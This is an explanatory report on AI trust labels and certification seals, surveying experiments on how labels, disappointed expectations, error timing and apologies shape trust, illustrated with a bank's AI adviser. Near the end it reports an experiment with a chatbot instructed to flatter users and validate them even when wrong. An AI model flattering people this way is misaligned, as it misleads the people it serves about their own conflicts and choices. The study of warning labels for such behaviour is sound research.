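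Customers who see the Digital Trust Label see a logo and four headings, which leave out most of the audit's content. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) describes how a company earns the label, which a Swiss foundation created. The company volunteers its product for an audit against 35 criteria: 12 on security, 8 on data protection, 9 on reliability and 6 on fair treatment of users. Outside auditors report on each criterion, a committee double-checks the report, and the company fixes any faults. The label lasts three years, with two audits in that time.

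Other seals are vaguer. Know Center (2026), an Austrian research centre, offers companies a "Trustworthy AI" seal that stands for, among other things, "verified quality and transparency" and "responsible use of AI". Those phrases could describe almost any well-run product, and a customer can't tell from them how often the system is right.

### What a seal can tell a customer

A company knows far more about its AI system than its customers do. Signalling theory, from economics, explains when a visible action by the better-informed side can narrow that gap. A signal is informative if it is much harder or more expensive to obtain for a bad system than for a good one.

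Customers can infer quality from a seal if getting one is profitable only for companies with good products. Suppose two banks offer AI advisers, and each would earn an extra €1 million from customers attracted by a seal. The audit costs €200,000. The careful bank's adviser would pass at once, so the bank would gain €800,000. The careless bank would first have to spend €2 million on repairs, so it doesn't apply. A customer who sees the seal can therefore infer that the adviser is good. If each bank could make its own seal for €500, both would have one and the customer could infer nothing. A high price alone would not help, because both banks would still profit from buying a seal from a certifier that charged €900,000 and passed everybody.

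By this reasoning, formal verification would be an excellent signal if customers saw the proof itself. Tausch and colleagues argue that a mathematical proof takes so much time and computing that companies are unlikely to misuse it. But customers see only a statement that a proof exists, which anybody can write. Faking a seal has consequences only if somebody catches the companies that do it. Scharowski and colleagues point out that some products carry the CE mark, which is supposed to show that a product meets EU rules, without meeting the standards behind it.

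A seal should change a customer's mind more when the audit is stricter. Suppose half of all AI advisers are trustworthy, and the audit passes 90% of the trustworthy ones and 10% of the rest. If every company must take the audit, a seal raises the probability that an adviser is trustworthy from 50% to 90%, and a missing seal lowers it to 10%. If the audit instead passed 80% of the untrustworthy advisers, a seal would raise the probability only to 53%.

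A missing seal means much less when audits are voluntary. If only a fifth of companies apply, at the same rate for good and bad advisers, an adviser with a seal from the strict audit still has a 90% probability of being good. But most advisers without a seal never took the audit, so a missing seal lowers the probability only from 50% to about 46%.

### Experiments in which labels raised trust

Scharowski and colleagues surveyed 302 people in Switzerland, matched to the population by age and gender. Each person chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison). They rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust the AI and how willing they would be to use it. They then read about the Digital Trust Label, answered questions about it, and rated the same two uses again, now assuming the AI had earned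 the label.

| Average rating | Without the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 |

The researchers report effect sizes of 0.27 to 0.51, which they call small to medium. Those figures equal the average gain divided by how much the gains varied from person to person. Dividing the average gain by the spread of the ratings instead, as is usual when comparing separate groups, gives effects of about 0.2 to 0.3.

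Even these effects may be overestimated, because the survey had no comparison group that rated the AI twice without a label. Between the two ratings, the survey also asked participants whether a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision. The 71% who said yes then had a reason to give a higher second rating. The foundation that owns the label paid 2,500 Swiss francs towards the survey but had no part in the analysis.

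De Almeida and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly choosing who saw a label. In their first study, 128 people, mostly young and living in Germany, imagined applying for a job at a company that used a fictional AI system called MyJob to assess applications. Those who saw a label rated MyJob's competence 0.95 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who did not, and their intention to use such systems was 1.10 points higher. Both effects are large, with a Cohen's d of about 0.8.

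The second study, with 232 people, added a more detailed label that listed seven principles of trustworthy AI from an EU expert group. The plain label raised ratings of competence by 2.06 points and the detailed one by 2.63. But the plain label's effect was less than half as large in the first study, which used the same label, scenario and recruitment method, and the two confidence intervals don't overlap. Something besides the label probably influenced at least one of the studies, so neither study gives a reliable estimate of a label's effect.

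The third study is the most informative. Its 846 participants came from an online panel and matched the British population by gender, age and ethnicity. Each rated two fictional systems, which either made important decisions about jobs and university places or recommended music and television series. One group saw the detailed label on the first system only, and the comparison group saw no labels.

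| Average rating (1 to 7) | First system, labelled | First system, comparison group | Second system, after a labelled one | Second system, comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 5.06 | 4.27 | 3.92 | 4.21 |
| Goodwill and integrity | 4.69 | 3.75 | 3.53 | 3.66 |
| Intention to use | 4.04 | 3.40 | 3.03 | 3.32 |

The label raised ratings of the first system's competence by about 0.7 standard deviations and intention to use it by about 0.4. Average intention rose only to the middle of the scale, from mild reluctance to indifference. The label worked about equally well for job applications and music. Scharowski and colleagues found larger gains when the stakes were high, but their participants rated the low-stakes uses higher from the start, so those ratings had less room to rise.

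Unlike a certificate, a rating label can also show bad results. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026), 100 people in Germany and Austria judged pictures of invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Some products had a traffic-light label that rated how well they met the EU group's seven principles as low, intermediate or high. Trust, acceptance, intention to use and the price participants said they would pay all rose with the rating. The label did not change their opinion of the brand, though they saw each brand with its label only once before rating it.

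Pfeuffer's statistical evidence that these effects exist is overwhelming, but it does not show how large they would be in a shop. Each participant saw all three colours in turn and knew little else about the products. Under those conditions, almost anyone would rate a green product above a red one.

### What people conclude from a missing label

The right-hand columns of the table show a spillover effect in de Almeida and colleagues' third study. People who had rated a labelled system thought the unlabelled one less competent than the comparison group did, by 0.29 points, or roughly 0.2 standard deviations. Their intention to use it was lower by the same amount. The small difference in perceived goodwill and integrity could be due to chance.

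Labels could harm honest companies that lack them. A start-up with a good adviser might lose customers to a large bank because the bank could afford an audit and the start-up could not. A missing label is a strong warning if every company has to be audited, but if few are, it is nearly meaningless and marking the start-up down for it is unfair.

The study also made a missing label unusually easy to notice. The researchers told everyone that some AI systems had received a label, and stated in the description of each unlabelled system that it "has not received a certification label", so that both groups would know labels existed. Ordinary products carry no such notice, so the spillover in real markets may be smaller.

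In Pfeuffer's experiment, by contrast, nobody commented on the missing labels, and participants rated unlabelled products about the same as those with the middle label. She had found the same pattern in an earlier study of data security and privacy labels. She regards it as a bias that leads people to trust some products and distrust others without justification, and she argues for compulsory labels with several levels.

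However, someone who knows nothing about a product can reasonably assume that it is average, so a middling guess is not necessarily a bias. The guess misleads her only if unlabelled products are usually much better or much worse than average, which an experiment with invented products can't show.

There is also a reason to use several levels that doesn't depend on the bias. Pfeuffer notes, as do Scharowski and colleagues, that when a product has no pass-or-fail certificate, customers cannot tell whether it failed the audit or never took one. A red label would show that it failed. But no company would choose to display one, so a label that can show a poor result probably has to be compulsory.

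### Experiments in which seals made no difference

Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, tested several kinds of seal for AI systems in a preregistered online study. The seals generally did not affect participants' trust, which rose only among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants understood seals for formal verification least well, yet verification was what they most wanted AI systems to have.

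Tausch and colleagues tested the two kinds of assurance on a robo-adviser, a program that invests people's money. Between December 2024 and January 2025, 520 people in Germany imagined that they had inherited €100,000 and could invest any part of it through an online bank. (The paper's abstract gives the sum as €10,000, but participants could invest up to €100,000.) The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four advisers:

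- a program called FinBot, with no information about its quality
- FinBot with a certificate from TÜV, a German inspection body best known for checking cars
- FinBot with a formal proof that it took account of clients' preferences
- a certified human adviser called Holger Müller

Participants saw mock pages from the bank's website, went through an interview about their finances and looked at a proposed portfolio. They then decided how much to invest and rated the adviser. The table shows the results for the three versions of FinBot.

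| Average unless stated | No information | Certified | Formally verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 |
| Distrust (1 to 5) | 3.97 | 3.93 | 3.92 |
| Feeling of knowing how the adviser works (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 |
| Amount invested | €51,700 | €54,500 | €56,000 |
| Median amount invested | €50,000 | €50,000 | €65,000 |

Neither the certificate nor the proof raised trust or lowered distrust. The study was large enough to rule out a substantial effect. Calculated from the published averages, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on trust runs from about −0.3 to +0.1 points for both. People who read about the proof felt they had a clearer idea of how FinBot worked, although they had learned almost nothing about it.

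The paper's title asks whether formal verification is "decisive for investment behavior", but the results do not support that claim. The differences in the amounts invested were not statistically significant (p = 0.54). If assurance had no effect, differences at least this large would arise by chance more than half the time. A second test, which did not assume that the amounts followed a bell curve, also found no significant difference.

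Tausch and colleagues nevertheless see a hint of an effect in the median investment, which was €15,000 higher for the verified adviser than for the certified one. Many people chose round numbers such as €50,000 or €80,000, so a few different choices could have moved the median a long way. The averages for those two advisers differed by only about €1,600. With the proof, the average investment was about €4,300 higher than for the adviser that came with no information, with a 95% interval of roughly −€3,000 to +€12,000. The study therefore does not rule out a useful effect on investment, but it provides no evidence of one.

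#### News of a gain or a loss

In the last stage, participants imagined that five years had passed. Half read that the adviser had gained 10% a year, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher after a gain than after a loss. On a seven-point scale, they rated its dependability 4.91 after a gain and 3.42 after a loss.

This result makes it less likely that bored participants or poor questions caused the earlier null results. The same people, answering the same trust questions, reacted strongly to information that mattered to them. Their trust was also correlated (0.46) with the amounts they had invested.

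Tausch and colleagues find the reaction worrying because investment results depend partly on luck, and participants had read that the market was one cause. A proof gives better information about an adviser's quality than five years of returns. But participants had also read that the investment strategy was a cause, so they had some reason to hold the adviser responsible.

The researchers expected a loss to damage trust more if the adviser was certified or verified, because customers would feel that someone had broken a promise. They found no clear sign of this. The fall in trust seemed to vary somewhat between the four advisers, but the researchers found no difference between any two of them in follow-up tests. However, participants only read about the loss, and people may react differently when a certified system they are using fails.

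### Why the results conflict

The third study by de Almeida and colleagues found an effect of about 0.7 standard deviations, while Tausch and colleagues could rule out an effect much above 0.1. Chance is unlikely to explain this difference. The table compares the set-ups.

| Experiment | What people read with the label | Source of the comparison ratings | Effect on trust, in standard deviations |
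|---|---|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues | A description of the label and its four groups of criteria | The same people, before they saw the label | About 0.3 |
| De Almeida and colleagues, third study | Experts had checked the system against criteria from an EU group | Others, who read that the system had no label | About 0.7 (competence) |
| Tausch and colleagues, certificate | TÜV had checked standards and processes, but this did not ensure that FinBot worked correctly | Others, who read nothing about quality | About −0.1 |
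| Tausch and colleagues, proof | A proof guaranteed correct results, but did not ensure proper standards and processes | Others, who read nothing about quality | About −0.1 |

Differences between the samples explain little. Most participants in de Almeida and colleagues' first two studies lived in Germany, as did those in the robo-adviser experiment. De Almeida and colleagues' third study found a clear effect in Britain.

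Another possibility is that seals help when people have doubts but add nothing once a system seems trustworthy enough, as research on websites cited by Tausch and colleagues suggests. If so, people should have trusted FinBot without a seal more than the fictional systems in the British study, but trust in both started a little more than halfway up their scales.

The comparison wording probably contributed to the effect in the British study. Telling people that a system "has not received a certification label" may lower their opinion of it and so make the labelled system look better. But this wording can't be the main reason for the conflict, because the first two studies found even larger effects without such a notice.

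A more likely explanation is that participants in the robo-adviser experiment read a plain statement of what the certificate or proof did not ensure. De Almeida and colleagues' participants read only favourable things, in a paragraph that mentioned expert checks and the European Commission, so some of the effect may come from the paragraph rather than the label. Honestly stating a seal's limits may make it much less persuasive.

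The amount of other information probably matters too. FinBot's users had a website, an interview and a portfolio to judge as well as the seal. People who judged MyJob were given a short description and a label that called it trustworthy, then asked how trustworthy it was, so many would have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. A real banking app is closer to the FinBot set-up.

Researchers could easily test these explanations by describing the same robo-adviser to several randomly chosen groups, varying only whether the text states a limit and how much else people learn about the adviser. For now, the evidence suggests that a label can raise trust when people know little else and read no caveats, and may do nothing otherwise.

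In the experiments with positive results, none of the labelled systems existed, and Pfeuffer paired her products and labels at random. Trust rose although the labels reflected no difference in quality, so a fraudulent label would presumably have worked just as well. The experiments measure how persuasive a label is, not whether it helps people tell good systems from bad ones. That depends on how strictly the certifier audits and whether anyone stops misuse of the label.

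### Opinions, intentions and reliance

Certificates appear more important to people in surveys than in experiments. Tausch and colleagues cite survey research in which about 71% of investors who had used robo-advisers called certification or professional titles very important when looking for a financial adviser. In the Swiss survey, 81% said they would rather use an AI system with a label than one without. But people who prefer a labelled product when all else is equal can still choose by price or habit.

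The positive studies measured trust, stated intentions and stated willingness to pay, but none recorded anyone relying on an AI system. The study with the imaginary inheritance comes closer to measuring behaviour, but participants could not lose their own money.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with warnings, the reverse of seals, involving 2,610 people and an AI system that tended to flatter its users. A plain notice that the system was an AI had no detectable effect. Two stronger warnings, one about the flattery and one about its impact, lowered several measures of trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, and participants said they were slightly less likely to return. Yet the warnings did little to reduce the influence of the AI's advice. A seal might similarly improve customers' opinion of an adviser without changing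 how much they rely on it.

### Who awards the seal

Scharowski and colleagues asked participants an open question about who should award a label. About 49% named the government, 37% a non-governmental organisation and 5% a company. In interviews with 12 other people, participants wanted auditors to have no financial ties to the companies they certified. Blösser and Weihrauch (2024), in *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, similarly found that consumers approved most of government certifiers, followed by non-profit and then for-profit ones.

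People can approve of a certifier without being influenced by it. *How to Certify AI* (Kahdan, Stead and Salge, 2024) came closer to measuring influence, using conjoint experiments with 203 people in Germany. Such experiments vary the features of invented options independently, as the Singapore experiment did with AI companies. The certifying organisation had the largest effect on how trustworthy people found an AI application. The criteria and frequency of certification had a moderate effect, while a code of conduct or self-certification had a negligible one.

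These rankings, like the Singapore ones, depend on the range of options. The choice of certifier can have a larger effect than the choice between yearly and two-yearly checks because its options differ more, from the company itself to a respected public body. Still, the low value of self-certification fits the Singapore result that companies following national or international standards earned higher grades than those following their own rules. It also fits signalling theory, since a company can award itself a seal at almost no cost.

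For high-risk uses, participants found a certificate for the application itself more convincing than one for the development process or the company's management system. For low-risk uses, they found a certificate for the management system most convincing.

A well-known certifier may not be enough to raise trust, though. TÜV is well known in Germany, but its certificate did not raise trust in the robo-adviser experiment. Given Wischnewski and colleagues' result, it would be worth checking whether the certificate raised trust among participants who trusted TÜV. Tausch and colleagues asked people how much they trusted certifiers such as TÜV, so their data could help answer this.

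Even a popular type of certifier will not suit everyone. About half of the Swiss participants did not name the government, and an official seal may do little to reassure people who distrust public authorities. The people a bank most wants to reassure may trust the fewest issuers.

### What people read into a seal

Customers may also take a seal to cover more than the auditor checked. De Almeida and colleagues predicted that labels would mainly affect judgements of competence, but only their second study supported this. In the third, the label raised ratings of goodwill and integrity at least as much as ratings of competence. One of the statements used to measure goodwill and integrity was "MyJob cares about my well-being". The label seems to have improved people's opinion of the system in general, since an audit can't establish that a program cares about anyone.

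A 1999 study of online shopping by Houston and Taylor, which Tausch and colleagues describe, found a similar problem with WebTrust, a seal for websites with sound business and security practices. Shoppers who saw the seal expected better products, which it did not cover. A customer who sees a security seal on the bank's adviser could likewise expect better investment advice.

People can misunderstand a label even when its words are familiar. Of the 12 people whom Scharowski and colleagues interviewed, 11 indicated that the label's definition of security matched their own. Nine did so for data protection and 8 for reliability, but only 2 for "fair user interaction", which covers equal treatment and price discrimination based on people's data.

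Some interviewees noticed that the label did not show how often an AI system was right, and worried that it could lead to "blind trust". In the larger survey, 55% thought the label addressed their concerns about AI and 21% thought it did not.

### Choices for someone designing a label

If the bank wants a label for its AI adviser, it has to make several decisions, and the most persuasive option is not always the most honest.

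- **The claim.** The label should report a specific result, such as "Correctly answered 95% of 1,000 customers' questions about fees, November 2026". "Trustworthy AI" invites customers to assume things that nobody tested.
- **The amount of detail.** The label that listed seven principles raised trust more than the plain one, but those were words rather than measurements. People interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) worried that technical figures would overwhelm or bore ordinary users. The bank could put one figure on the label and link to the rest.
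- **The object of the certificate.** For an adviser that handles people's savings, the certificate should cover the adviser itself. The bank can mention its management standards elsewhere.
- **The issuer.** The bank should ask customers whom they would believe, especially those who distrust the adviser, before it chooses a certifier. It should also disclose who paid for the audit.
- **An existing label or a new one.** Scharowski and colleagues warn that many labels with different standards confuse people, as has happened with environmental labels. One person interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* wanted a central scheme so that "not everyone is allowed to make up their own label". A new label makes sense only if no existing one covers the claim.
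- **Pass or fail, or several levels.** A graded label gives customers more information and lets them compare products. It needs published thresholds, which Pfeuffer thinks experts from several fields would have to agree on, and probably a law that makes companies display poor grades.
- **The limits.** The label should state the main thing that the audit did not check, such as the quality of investment advice, even if this makes it less persuasive.
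- **Protection against fakes.** The label should link to a register on the certifier's own website that shows the version tested, the date of the audit and the date on which the certificate expires. The certifier needs the power to withdraw the label, and should announce publicly when it does so.
- **The test before launch.** The bank should compare randomly chosen groups that see no label, the label alone, and the label with its limits, and ask them factual questions about what the auditor checked. It needs about 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. One more group should see a label reporting a poor result. If their trust does not fall, people are reacting to the logo without reading the label.

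## What happens to trust when the system works or fails in use

Experiments in which people use a system and see it succeed or fail suggest that this experience soon affects their trust more than a certificate does. A customer who has never used a bank's AI adviser has little besides its certification seal to judge it by. After a month of asking it questions, she can also judge it by its answers, including any that turned out to be wrong.

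### Certified systems that disappoint

In a 2026 experiment by Wischnewski and colleagues, 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. The researchers varied whether the system had a certificate and how reliable it was. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary of the study, reports that participants trusted the certified system more than the uncertified one before using it (an average rating of 3.53 against 3.19). They were also slightly less vigilant with it (3.67 against 3.87).

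After people had used the system, the certificate no longer directly affected their trust, and the system's reliability was the strongest predictor of both trust and vigilance. But an unreliable system fell further short of people's expectations if it had a certificate, and this disappointment was associated with lower trust. In the robo-adviser experiment, where people only read about a loss, a certificate did not clearly make the reaction worse. Even if trust in the certified system fell more, it did not necessarily end up lower, because it started higher.

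The certificate also had a benefit, because people with an unreliable system followed its correct advice more often if it was certified. Perhaps people who have seen a system fail start to reject its good advice along with the bad, and the certificate made them slower to do so. However, a certificate that simply made people more obedient would lead them to follow more wrong advice as well as more correct advice. A bank that wants to know whether its certificate helps has to count how often people follow each kind.

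Disappointed expectations seem to matter for uncertified systems too. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people to rate six job applicants using each applicant's CV and a suitability score from an AI system. Three of the scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Participants trusted the system less when its scores were wrong, and how far a score violated their expectations statistically accounted for the whole drop. It accounted for only part of the change in behaviour, which the researchers measured by how far participants' ratings differed from the system's. The researchers chose this causal order after preregistering a different one, so the result needs a new test.

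Half of the participants also saw an explanation of each score. They stayed closer to the wrong scores than participants who saw no explanations, even though engineers often hope that explanations will help users spot mistakes.

### Choosing between systems of hidden quality

Economists use the term "market for lemons" for a market in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) set up a small market of this kind for AI systems. Their 330 participants each made 30 decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was fake. For each decision, they could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems. They then learned whether the answer was right, and earned a small bonus if it was. A new set of ten systems appeared every time, so nobody could find a good one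 and stay with it.

Good systems were right 90% of the time and poor ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were poor. Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw how accurate each system had been in testing. Every good system had a high accuracy label, but so did a third of the poor ones, which had done well in testing but did badly in use because of flaws in their training data.

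Based on earlier studies, the researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own. The table shows how often a delegated answer would be right, calculated from the design, and how often participants delegated.

| Poor systems out of ten | Right if chosen at random | Right if chosen by accuracy label | Decisions delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 60% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 48% |
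| 9 | 23% | 34% | 33% |

A typical participant would have earned the most by always delegating when three systems were poor, delegating only if she could see the labels when six were poor, and never delegating when nine were poor. Participants adjusted in the right direction but far too little, and 30 rounds of feedback barely improved their estimates of how many systems were poor.

The last column combines participants who saw labels with those who did not, because the labels made no significant difference to how often people delegated, though they did change which systems people picked. With three poor systems, participants who saw labels got about 1.2 more decisions right out of every ten, and with six, about 0.8 more. With nine, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. Erlei and colleagues suggest that the labels may have become harder to use, but much of the decline is due to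 the number of poor systems with a high accuracy label. When nine systems are poor, so are three of the four with that label, so even someone who used the labels perfectly would pick a poor system three times out of four.

Another 30 people faced nine poor systems but also saw the quality of each system's training data, so they could always identify the good one. They almost never chose a poor system. Yet they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, although the good system was right 90% of the time. Delegating every decision would have given each of them about five more correct answers out of 30. They may have overrated their own judgement, wanted to stay in control or suspected a hidden flaw, but the experiment cannot separate these reasons. The group was small, so the true delegation rate could be quite different.

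The market was harsher than most real ones, since a system that gets 15% of yes-or-no questions right is much worse than a coin toss. Still, the result suggests that a bank should not expect publishing its adviser's accuracy to attract many new users. The figure can help customers choose a better adviser, but the bank would miss that benefit if it counted only how many people used its own adviser.

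### The timing and severity of errors

Two systems with the same error rate can earn different amounts of trust. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025), 364 people viewed 14 images that an AI system had classified. Some imagined they were military operators looking for security risks, and others imagined they were protecting children from harmful images on social media. In most groups, the system wrongly flagged one harmless image, which came first, last or at a random point. The other groups saw no mistakes. In a preliminary study, 117 people had judged which mistakes were severe.

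Trust was lowest, at 2.72 on a five-point scale, when a severe mistake came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild mistake came last. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Some people who saw a mistake at the start said the later correct answers had persuaded them to trust the system, mostly in the social media scenario.

The differences between individual groups were statistically significant only in the military scenario. There, a severe final mistake lowered trust by 0.85 points compared with no mistake. In the social media scenario the drop was 0.55 points, which could be due to chance because each group had only about 23 people. The study therefore does not show that such errors are harmless on social media, or that the setting changes their effect. When the researchers left out the groups that saw no mistakes, the evidence that lateness and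 severity increase each other's effect on trust also weakened (p = 0.08).

Participants rated their trust right after the last image, when a late mistake was fresh in their minds. A bank's customers keep coming back, so a bad answer may matter less to them a few days later. Freel and colleagues also cite two robot studies with conflicting results, one in which late errors did more damage to trust and another in which severe early errors did.

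Freel and colleagues warn that companies could exploit the effect by making sessions end on a success. An adviser that finished every conversation with an easy question might seem more trustworthy without being more accurate.

### Whether trust recovers after a failure

People seem to be less forgiving of AI than of other people. OwnYourAI's *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a summary of another experiment, reports that the weight people gave to advice fell by 0.45 on average after errors by an AI and by 0.34 after errors by human experts. The weight is 0 if someone ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it completely. Someone who first estimates that a repair will cost €100, hears an estimate of €200 and settles on €150 gives the advice a weight of 0.5.

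*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) measured trust at each step as a robot succeeded, failed and then apologised with a sad face, in an experiment with two tasks. Average trust started at 65.3.

| Average trust | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| After a success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After a failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |

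Trust regained 44% of what it had lost in the first task and 38% in the second, and finished at 61.0, slightly below its starting level. These averages don't show how much of the recovery came from the apology, since some of it might have happened without it.

Trust becomes harder to repair when failures repeat. Wadley-Michigan (2023), in *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes*, describes a study in which apologies, denials, explanations and promises all failed to fully restore trust after three mistakes. *When Robots Say No* (2025) notes that research on repeated failures may be limited because the next failure might come before trust has had time to recover.

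Promising to do better is the riskiest response to a failure. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites earlier research in which trust fell further when a robot made this promise and failed again than when it offered no response. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) also cites evidence that broken promises damage trust more than simpler responses that fail. Combining an explanation with an apology has worked better, and *Oops, I Did It Again* reports that specific explanations work better than generic ones.

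Similar methods can work for chatbots. TU Dortmund describes an experiment that simulated customer service at an online shop and compared strategies for repairing trust. Showing which words had led the chatbot to its answer, offering the user several options, and apologizing each raised trust compared with no repair. Asking the user questions did not. Klein, Wurm and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* that telling users about a failure helps them calibrate their trust, whatever the timing.

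#### What people think caused the failure

*When Trust Breaks* (Meywirth, Janson and Söllner, 2026) reviews 62 studies and divides the process into four stages: the failure, the person's attempt to make sense of it, the response she receives, and the trust that results. The second stage matters because the same failure can be explained as a mistake or as bad faith. If the bank's adviser recommends an expensive fund, a customer may think that it misread her answers or that the bank wanted the commission. *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* (2026) describes how a failure of competence can lead people to doubt a chatbot's integrity.

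*When Robots Say No* cites a navigation experiment in which blaming outside factors restored trust the most and blaming a lack of integrity restored it the least. The summary of the apology experiment also reports that AI apologies worked better when they blamed outside causes, especially in tasks with objectively right answers. However, *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* (2025) describes the evidence as conflicting and reports that other studies found accepting responsibility helped.

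The bank should give the real cause of an error, even if another explanation would restore more trust. If its own outdated fee table caused the error, blaming a data supplier might win customers back, but it would be a lie. Customers who know the real cause also know which other answers to doubt. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* (2025) similarly argues that explanations after an AI error should clarify the system's limits rather than offer a generic acknowledgement.

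Even a real improvement in an AI system may not restore trust. Velloso, Goncalves and their colleagues (2024) point out that people often use AI for tasks they cannot judge themselves. Users who can't tell whether an answer is right may not notice that the system has improved since its errors.

### When opinions change but reliance does not

A fall in trust does not always lead people to rely on a system less. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies of AI advice in risky or uncertain situations. Only one deliberately introduced AI errors and measured how people responded. In that study, trust ratings fell modestly and reliance fell even less. One experiment is limited evidence, and the shortage of others makes it harder to predict how customers will behave after a failure.

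*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* reports an experiment in which warnings lowered people's trust in a flattering chatbot but did little to reduce its influence. Participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable. Throughout the conversation, some saw a banner stating that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". For others, the banner added that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

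People who saw either banner felt almost as much in the right about their conflict as people who saw no banner, with differences of 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations. Their intention to apologise or make amends also hardly changed. None of these differences was statistically significant.

The contrast is less sharp than the title suggests. The researchers decided in advance that the smallest effect that would matter was 0.15 standard deviations. For people's belief that they were right, the confidence intervals extend to about 0.2, so a useful effect of the banners remains possible. The study clearly ruled out a useful effect only for the stronger banner, and only on people's intention to make amends. It also recorded what people said they intended, not whether anyone apologised.

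The banners may have had only a weak effect because they did not change how understood and cared for people felt, which may be how flattery works on them. The researchers recommend improving the model's behaviour as well as testing warnings. By the same reasoning, a line under the bank's adviser that reads "AI can make mistakes" may lower customers' opinion of it without helping them catch its mistakes.

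### Which errors to fix first

Ranking errors by harm is better than ranking them by how much they reduce trust. Suppose the adviser misstates a fee by €2 in one answer out of 100 and recommends a transaction that costs the customer €5,000 in one out of 10,000. The fee error costs customers an average of €0.02 per answer and the bad transaction €0.50, so the rarer error deserves attention first.

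Severe errors often harm customers and reduce their trust, but an error that nobody notices can do harm without reducing trust. A customer who pays slightly too much for a fund every year may never find out, so her trust stays high and she never complains. If the bank fixes only the errors that customers report, it will raise trust but leave the hidden harm in place. It needs its own audits to find the other errors.

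### What to say before and after a failure

Before release, the bank should tell customers roughly how often the adviser is wrong and which questions it most often gets wrong. A statement such as "About one answer in 20 about fees is wrong, most often for international transfers" gives customers a realistic expectation and something to check. The studies of disappointed expectations suggest that this would reduce the loss of trust after an error, though they did not test such a statement. It may also make the adviser less appealing at first, just as caveats seem to make seals less appealing.

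When the adviser fails, the bank should tell the affected customers what went wrong, which answers to check and what it has changed. It should apologise, but not promise that the error will never happen again unless it can prevent it. Once the bank has fixed the problem, it can publish the error rates from before and after the fix, because customers may have no other way to notice the improvement.

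If the adviser explains its recommendations, engineers should test the explanations on wrong recommendations as well as right ones. An explanation that makes people more likely to accept both only makes the adviser more persuasive.

### How overtrust and undertrust show in usage data

The number of people who use an AI adviser, or how often they take its advice, is a poor measure of whether their trust is calibrated. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) describes two measures researchers use: how often people agree with a system overall, and how often they agree with it when it is wrong.

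Suppose auditors check 1,000 of the adviser's recommendations and find 950 right and 50 wrong. The table shows what three groups of customers might have done with the recommendations.

| Customers | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Followed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept nearly everything | 855 of 950 (90%) | 45 of 50 (90%) | 90% |
| Catch most errors | 855 of 950 (90%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 86.5% |
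| Reject most advice | 380 of 950 (40%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 39% |

The overall rates for the top two groups are nearly the same, although one group catches four in five errors and the other only one in ten. The bottom group catches as many errors as the middle one but rejects most of the good advice.

The estimates are rough because they are based on only 50 wrong recommendations. The 95% confidence interval for the 90% in the top row runs from about 79% to 96%. To get more cases, the bank can look up what customers did with each wrong answer it later discovers, but it should not plant errors in a live service.

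Following wrong advice isn't always overtrust. In the market experiment, someone who delegated every decision to a system that was right 90% of the time would have followed all its mistakes and still done much better than on her own. Following a mistake is a sign of overtrust when the customer had a good way to notice it, for example because the adviser reported low confidence or the fee page beside the advice gave a different figure. Rejecting sound advice isn't always undertrust either, since a customer may refuse to invest in oil companies. Undertrust is more likely if she then picks a fund that does worse by her own stated goals.

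Changes over time provide further clues:

- **After an update that makes the adviser less accurate**, customers who overtrust it go on following its advice as often as before.
- **After a repair**, customers who undertrust it stay away, or keep phoning the bank to confirm answers that are now reliably right.
- **When the adviser reports low confidence**, customers who overtrust it approve its recommendations as quickly as usual, without opening the supporting documents.
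- **When the adviser reports high confidence and has earned it**, customers who undertrust it still check every answer.

Each pattern can have another cause. Customers may keep using a worse adviser because their branch has closed, or leave a better one because a rival is cheaper. The bank can interview a small sample of customers to find out why, and should compare groups that received the same update at different, randomly chosen times.

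## Measuring whether public opinion has changed

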